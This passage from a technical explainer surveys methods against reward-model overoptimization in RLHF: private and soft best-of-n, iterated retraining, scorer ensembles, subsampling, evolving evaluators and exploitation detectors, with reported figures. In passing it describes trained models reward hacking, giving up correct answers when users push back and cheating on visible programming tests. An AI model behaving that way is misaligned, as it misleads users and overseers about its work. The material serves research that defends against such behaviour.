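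Jain and colleagues make the rule private by adding Gaussian noise to the cutoff and to every score in the second batch. The developer can then use $\beta$ to limit overoptimization and the noise to set the level of privacy. The noise weakens the guarantee by replacing $\varepsilon_{RM}^2$ with $\varepsilon_{RM}^2+R\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the total noise. With $\varepsilon_{RM}=0.35$, $R=1$ and $\sigma=0.25$, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises by about 74%.

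### Results with 4,096 candidates

Jain and colleagues compared the methods on questions with checkable answers. For Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, accuracy changed by these percentages relative to the starting model:

| Scorer | Best-of-n | Private best-of-n | Private rejection sampler | Rejection sampler without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.18 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | −1.87 | 1.15 | 1.68 | 2.00 |
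| Llama, 3 billion | 7.64 | 6.90 | 7.46 | 7.61 |
| Armo, 7 billion | 6.47 | 5.78 | 6.63 | 6.81 |

The standard errors are about 0.8 to 1.2, so the differences for the two larger scorers could be due to chance. For the weakest scorer, noise clearly prevented a loss, but there was almost no gain.

The tests covered 36 combinations of three starting models, three sets of questions and four scorers. Best-of-n did worse than the starting model in ten combinations, while each private method did worse in only one. However, the private rejection sampler beat ordinary best-of-n in 24 combinations, and private best-of-n beat it in just 15. Adding noise sometimes removed most of a large gain. With Gemma-2-2B as the starting model and Armo as the scorer, best-of-n raised accuracy on university-level mathematics and chemistry questions by 23%, but private best-of-n raised it by 1%.

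The comparison also favors the softer methods because Jain and colleagues tuned the noise and $\beta$ for accuracy on held-out questions but fixed best-of-n at 4,096 candidates. A developer could have used the same held-out questions to choose a smaller $n$. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, also needs sample responses with known true rewards. A developer therefore needs some trustworthy labels to decide how soft the choice should be.

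Softening slightly reduced quality in a test on open-ended requests. A separate language model judged the answers, and ordinary best-of-n showed no sign of overoptimization up to 4,096 candidates. Ordinary best-of-n had a higher win rate than private best-of-n in all 12 comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points. Most of these differences were about as large as their standard errors, so any single one could be due to chance. Aminian and colleagues found that softening reduced the harm from large $n$ with a weak scorer. Their theory favors ordinary best-of-n when the scorer is exact.

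### One label or a shared bias

Softening limits how strongly the search favors a high score, regardless of why the score is high, while privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result. The same noise can provide both protections.

Differential privacy does little to reduce a bias that many annotators share. If changing one person's data can change a probability by at most a factor of $e^{0.8}$, changing 20 people's data can change it by a factor of up to $e^{16}$, or about 9 million. If thousands of annotators preferred long answers, removing any one of them would barely change how much the scorer rewards length.

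Softening reduces the effect of such a bias but doesn't remove it. If the response that scores 0.9 in the example is overrated because it is long, softmax selection with $\sigma=0.3$ returns it 67% of the time instead of always. The scorer will overrate long answers to the next prompt too, and fresh noise won't change the direction of the error.

### Averaging the noise away

An adaptive search can average out noise that is drawn anew for each query by repeating the query. Suppose it runs private best-of-n on the same two responses many times. With Gumbel noise, the higher-scoring response wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-g/\sigma})$, where $g$ is the gap between the scores. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the search can estimate the gap from the choices, just as a difference in quality can be estimated from annotators' choices. With a gap of 0.1 and $\sigma=0.25$, the higher-scoring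 response wins 60% of the time. After about 70 repeats, it has roughly a 95% chance of being the more frequent winner.

The program could store its noise, so that a repeated query always gets the same answer. This wouldn't stop a search that combines scores from different responses. In the linear example with 1,000 features, 1,000 exact scores let the search raise the scorer error by $31.6s$. If every score had independent noise with a standard deviation of $s$, as large as the variation in the error, the search could still raise the error by about $30s$ using 10,000 scores, ten times as many.

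Enforcing a total privacy budget prevents this. Every answer uses some of the budget, and the program stops answering before the total exceeds the limit. Jain and colleagues' private rejection sampler bases the deduction for each prompt on how many responses it rejected before accepting one, since every rejection reveals something about the scores. Before each prompt, the program checks that the remaining budget covers the worst case. Afterwards, it deducts only the amount used, which is usually much lower. With a total $\varepsilon$ of 50 and at most 16 candidates per prompt, it answered about three times as many prompts as when it deducted the worst case each time.

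Jain and colleagues report how much privacy budget each method uses with the Armo scorer, again setting the sensitivity to the scorer's whole range. At their highest noise level, the private rejection sampler uses 3.85 per prompt on average, so a budget of 50 covers only about 13 prompts. Private best-of-n uses 0.78 per prompt and could answer 64, but its choice is close to random, because a response with the highest possible score is at most 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as one with the lowest.

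Such a strict budget does limit adaptive search. Because the sensitivity covers the scorer's whole range, the guarantee would hold even if someone replaced the entire scorer. The 64 choices can therefore reveal at most 50 nats about the scorer, and Russo and Zou's bound limits the average error the search can gain to $10s$, provided the search starts with no information about the errors. A sensitivity based on one person's influence would allow many more queries but would lose this protection against biases that many people share.

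Reinforcement learning would use up either kind of budget. Suppose that a training run needs a million scores between 0 and 1, that one person can change any score by at most 0.1, and that the total privacy loss $\varepsilon$ is limited to 50. If the losses from each score add up, each score needs noise of about 2,000 points. If the guarantee is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a million, the total loss grows more slowly, but each score still needs noise of about 20 points. Training the scorer privately would avoid adding this noise, but it would not remove shared biases either.

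Jain and colleagues' accounting allows each new prompt to depend on all earlier responses. But for any one prompt, both of their methods draw candidates without using the scores. The researchers leave open how to extend the methods to a search that uses scores to revise its answer to the same prompt.

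## Replacing the scorer or using several

Limiting feedback, adding noise and selecting more softly all leave the scorer unchanged. In data analysis, the simplest protection is to use a fresh sample for every adaptive round, so $k$ rounds need $k$ samples.

Similarly, a developer can collect new comparisons of the current language model's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and then train the language model again. But an analyst chooses a query before testing it on fresh data, whereas the developer collects fresh labels before training a new language model against the resulting scorer. The labels give a fair measurement of the old language model but no guarantee for the new one, which would need fresh comparisons after training, as in a promotion test. In Tang and colleagues' bound on scorer error, $C\sqrt L$, fresh labels bring $C$ back to 1 at the start of a round, and the training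 that follows raises it again.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much this helps. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer in place of human annotators, and ran four rounds. In each round, the latest version of a 410-million-parameter language model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold scorer marked the better one. They then trained a small proxy scorer on these labels, starting from the same checkpoint every time, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They repeated nearly all configurations with eight random seeds.

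In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. In the fourth, they stayed positive at that distance under every way of combining the labels. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third. Overoptimization recurred in every round, and no configuration eliminated it. The distributions of proxy and gold scores, put on a common scale, also moved apart at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first.

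Wolf and colleagues compared three sets of choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new scorer | All rounds, latest round only, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Score used in training | Latest scorer, average of all scorers, lowest score, or one scorer with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70-million-parameter scorers; with 160 million, the average and the lowest score came close to using all labels |
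| Starting point for the language model | Original model, previous round's model, or a blend | The original model was the most reliable |

By the fourth round, a scorer trained on all the labels had 4,000 of them and the others had 1,000, so its advantage may come simply from having more data. The scorers trained only on the latest labels prevented the collapse with no more labels than in the first round, so it must matter which responses the labels describe. Wolf and colleagues don't report a run with 4,000 labels collected at the start, which would show how much of the remaining improvement needed later rounds.

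Better scorers did not fix a language model that was already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the model's parameters with those of an earlier starting point gave steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs.

Retraining could stop if it reached a scorer that stayed the same after another round of optimization and labeling. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees convergence to such a scorer under certain conditions. One condition, which PPO generally doesn't satisfy, is that a small change in the scorer causes only a small change in the responses. Even a stable scorer could share a bias with its annotators, and an experiment with a gold scorer can't reveal such a bias.

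A cheaper alternative is to reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to responses that the language model is now more likely to write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduced this approach, and Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It needs old comparisons whose responses resemble the new ones. If the language model has become a thousand times more likely to write one response in the data, that response gets a thousand times the weight, so a few labels can determine the result.

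### Combining scores

Developers can also train several scorers and combine their scores, which is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of doing so. The first takes the mean, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{mean}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_J)-\lambda\,\text{variance}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_J)$$

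Suppose four of five scorers give response A one point and the fifth gives it six, while all five give response B 1.5 points. With $\lambda=0.5$, the results are:

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus penalty | 0.0 | 1.5 |

A single large error is enough for A to win under the mean, but not under the other two rules. Using the lowest score makes sense only if all the scorers share the same zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

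Coste and colleagues trained five scorers on the same data with different random seeds and used the gold scorer that Wolf and colleagues later reused. With 44-million-parameter scorers and best-of-12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single scorer, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the ensemble's scores led to overoptimization, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single scorer needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

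Eisenstein and colleagues found that it matters whether scorers come from the same pretraining run. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, at each of three sizes, and turned each model into five scorers per task. The 25 scorers for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. But when two scorers from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Scorers from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices.

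Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single scorers. Neither kind eliminated the problem, because all the scorers in an ensemble rewarded the same bad habits. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

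*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about averaging scorers. Suppose a developer draws $n$ scorers independently from the same training process and finds the language model that maximizes their mean score minus a KL penalty. As $n$ grows, that model's true reward approaches that of a language model optimized for $\bar r$, the average scorer the process would produce. The difference shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so using four times as many scorers halves it.

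An ensemble therefore removes the part of the error that changes with retraining, $\hat r-\bar r$, and leaves the bias, $\bar r-r^*$. Which errors count as bias depends on what the developer varies between training runs. If only the fine-tuning seed changes, every mistake that comes from pretraining or from the labels remains in $\bar r$. The theorem gives a rate, but the bound is hardly usable because its constant can be as large as five billion with scores between −1 and 1 and a KL penalty of weight 0.1.

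### Two scorers with related errors

The benefit of a second scorer is easy to calculate in the earlier Gaussian example, where quality has a standard deviation of 0.8 and each scorer's error has a standard deviation of $s=0.6$. If the two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean score has variance

$$\frac{s^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Best-of-100 then gives these gains:

| Scorers | True gain | Scorer error gained |
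|---|---|---|
| One | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| Two, correlation 0.75 | 1.64 | 0.81 |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 1.68 | 0.71 |
| Two, correlation 0 | 1.77 | 0.50 |

A perfect scorer would gain 2.01. With a correlation of 0.75, the second scorer provides only a tenth of the missing improvement.

More scorers soon stop helping. As Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, note, the mean of $J$ equally accurate scorers is as good as the mean of

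$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This never exceeds $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand scorers are worth less than two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models used as judges. By the formula, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on about 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

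Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four scorers was equivalent to about 1.5 scorers. They also tested every combination of five scorers on school mathematics problems, with up to 32 candidate answers from a small language model. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Selecting the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, although 37% had at least one correct candidate. Five other rules, including taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, gave between 7.5% and 10.8%, and none was clearly better or worse than the mean.

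Disagreement penalties can't detect an error that all the scorers share. If every scorer gives long answers two extra points, the scores are the same as if long answers were truly two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by adding any function of the response to the true reward and subtracting it from every scorer's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as a human check or a program that verifies answers.

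Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how often an 8-billion-parameter language model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Ordinary PPO raised the rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. Training on the mean of several scorers raised it only to 49.8%, but the model's helpfulness score was also lower, at 66.9 instead of 79.2.

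An adaptive search needs fewer extra queries than best-of-n to cancel the benefit of an ensemble. In the linear example with 1,000 features, the search can raise the error by $s\sqrt n$ with $n$ queries. Averaging two scorers with unrelated errors divides this by $\sqrt2$, so 100 queries raise the error by $7.1s$ instead of $10s$, but 200 queries bring it back to $10s$. Best-of-n's error grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so it would need about 10,000 samples instead of 100 to make up the same factor.

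Afrin and Shihab extend their best-of-n bound to adaptive search by assuming that the next response's error still averages zero given everything the search has seen. This assumption fails if the search has learned which responses the ensemble overrates, and they acknowledge that it can also fail when a language model trains against the scorers.

### Answering from a random subset

Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that a reusable dataset can be much smaller than $wT$ points, the cost of fresh data, if each of $T$ queries sees only $w$ randomly chosen points and has few possible answers. With $|Y|$ possible answers, and leaving out constants, the dataset needs about

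$$n=w\sqrt{T\,|Y|}$$

points. Random choice provides the protection, so the mechanism doesn't have to add noise.

To estimate an average, the mechanism draws a random point, evaluates the analyst's function on it, and records a "yes" vote with probability equal to the result. It repeats this $k$ times and reports the share of "yes" votes. With 10,000 points and 625 adaptive queries, each answer can use about 400 votes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For an answer near 50%, the randomness of the votes alone then produces a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

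Each vote reveals very little about any one record, because it was probably computed from a different one. Blanc bounds the information in all the answers by four times the number of votes divided by $n$, so the 250,000 votes in the example reveal at most 100 nats about the whole dataset. Russo and Zou's result then limits the average error that an analyst could cause in the next sample average to about seven percentage points. Differential privacy gives a much weaker guarantee here. If only one record would produce a "yes", replacing it changes the chance of that answer from one in 10,000 to zero, and no finite $\varepsilon$ allows that change. Blanc's proof averages over the records instead of considering the worst one.

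The result applies directly to the prompts a developer uses to measure language models. Suppose the developer has 1,000 independently drawn prompts and scores lie between 0 and 1. If each measurement uses 100 votes from random prompts, the formula allows about 100 adaptive measurements, compared with ten if each used 100 fresh prompts. Measuring this way prevents overfitting to the prompts but does not correct the scorer's errors.

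Reinforcement learning already uses random batches of prompts. Blanc mentions stochastic gradient descent as an algorithm that subsamples its data, but the guarantee also requires few possible answers. A gradient with billions of components has far too many possible values for the bound to be useful.

A developer could also answer each query with a randomly chosen member of an ensemble. The scorers would then take the place of the data points, and the population would be every scorer the training process could produce. If the scorers were drawn independently and each answer were a single bit, 10,000 queries would need at least about 140 scorers, again leaving out constants, and five scorers would cover about 12 queries.

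Scorers trained on the same labels, or from the same pretrained model, are not independent draws from that population. Blanc shows why independence matters with a dataset that is either all ones or all zeros, with equal probability, so one random point reveals the entire dataset. Similarly, one answer could reveal a bias that all the scorers share. Defining the population more narrowly, as all scorers with the same labels and pretrained model but different seeds, would limit the guarantee to errors that vary with the seed.

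Even with independent scorers, the theorem would only show that the answers are representative of the training process, and the average scorer which that process produces can still be biased. No one has proved that random selection limits exploitation when the scorers share data, or when a search uses full scores to change a language model. A search could also average out the random choice by repeating its queries, as it can with added noise.

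### Letting evaluators evolve

Liu and colleagues' *Janus*, whose frozen protein scorer illustrated overoptimization, updates its scorers during the search. A language model writes candidate programs for an engineering task and also writes fast evaluators that predict how well the candidates will perform. *Janus* uses real tests, mostly slow simulations, to set the evaluators' parameters and choose which evaluators to keep. It gives evaluators more weight for ranking the best candidates near the top than for predicting every result accurately.

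Janus uses the predictions only to decide which candidates to test. A candidate must pass a real evaluation before it can join the population that later programs descend from, so an overrated candidate can waste a test but can't become the parent of more overrated candidates. Janus also sends some new candidates straight to a real test, in case all the evaluators underrate a good one.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that evolved only the programs, on five tasks with three runs each. Janus reached 99% of that search's final improvement with 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average. The reduction ranged from 16.7% for an optical component (from 48 evaluations to 40) to 82.8% for managing perishable stock (from 29 to 5).

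Keeping the first evaluators throughout reduced the final improvement on the optical task from 656% to 430%, and using only one evaluator reduced it to 341%. No version of Janus in these tests admitted untested candidates, so the results don't show how much the real-evaluation rule contributed.

In preference optimization, human judgment is the equivalent of a real test. If a program repeatedly edits one response, people could approve each version before the program builds on it. Reinforcement learning uses too many responses for people to approve each one, but a promotion test could check each checkpoint before the next round starts from it. Human verdicts also vary more than simulation results, so one favorable comparison would be weak evidence.

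### Discounting suspicious responses

Other methods keep the frozen scorer but give less weight to scores that look unreliable. Training makes a response more or less likely depending on whether it scored above or below the average for its prompt. Ono and colleagues propose calculating how much the weights in the scorer's last layer would have to change to move the response to the other side of that average. If a response scores $A$ points above the average and its features are a distance $D$ from the average features, the weights would have to change by $A/D$.

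Two responses might both lead by 0.5 points, one with features at a distance of 1 and the other at a distance of 10. Reversing the first lead takes a change of 0.5 in the weights, while reversing the second takes only 0.05, so the second response has less influence on training. Ono and colleagues' method needs only one scorer, and in tests with gold scorers it had higher win rates in most settings than competing methods, including an ensemble with a disagreement penalty. However, a strong bias toward long answers could give an overrated response a large lead that no small change in the weights would reverse.

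Beigi and colleagues train a separate detector of exploitative responses. One language model learns to get high scores from a frozen scorer, and the detector learns to use the scorer's internal representations to distinguish that model's exploitative responses from good ones. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the detector then reduces the reward for responses that are probably exploitative.

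In the test with disagreeing users, this lowered the rate at which models abandoned correct answers to 36.4%, close to the 34.1% before reinforcement learning, and the helpfulness score was 78.6. On programming tasks, where models could cheat on visible tests, the cheating rate was 56.9% with ordinary PPO, 40.6% with the ensemble and 18.4% with the detector, compared with 3.8% before reinforcement learning. Detectors trained on one kind of exploitation also helped against others.

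To reduce a reward, the detector multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. A developer would therefore have to set the scorer's zero low enough that exploitative responses have positive scores.

The detector's examples of exploitation also come from a formula instead of human judgments. The formula selects responses that outscore the one people preferred but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction. It may therefore miss errors that the original comparisons also contain. The detector stays frozen while the language model trains, so a long enough search could exploit its errors too.
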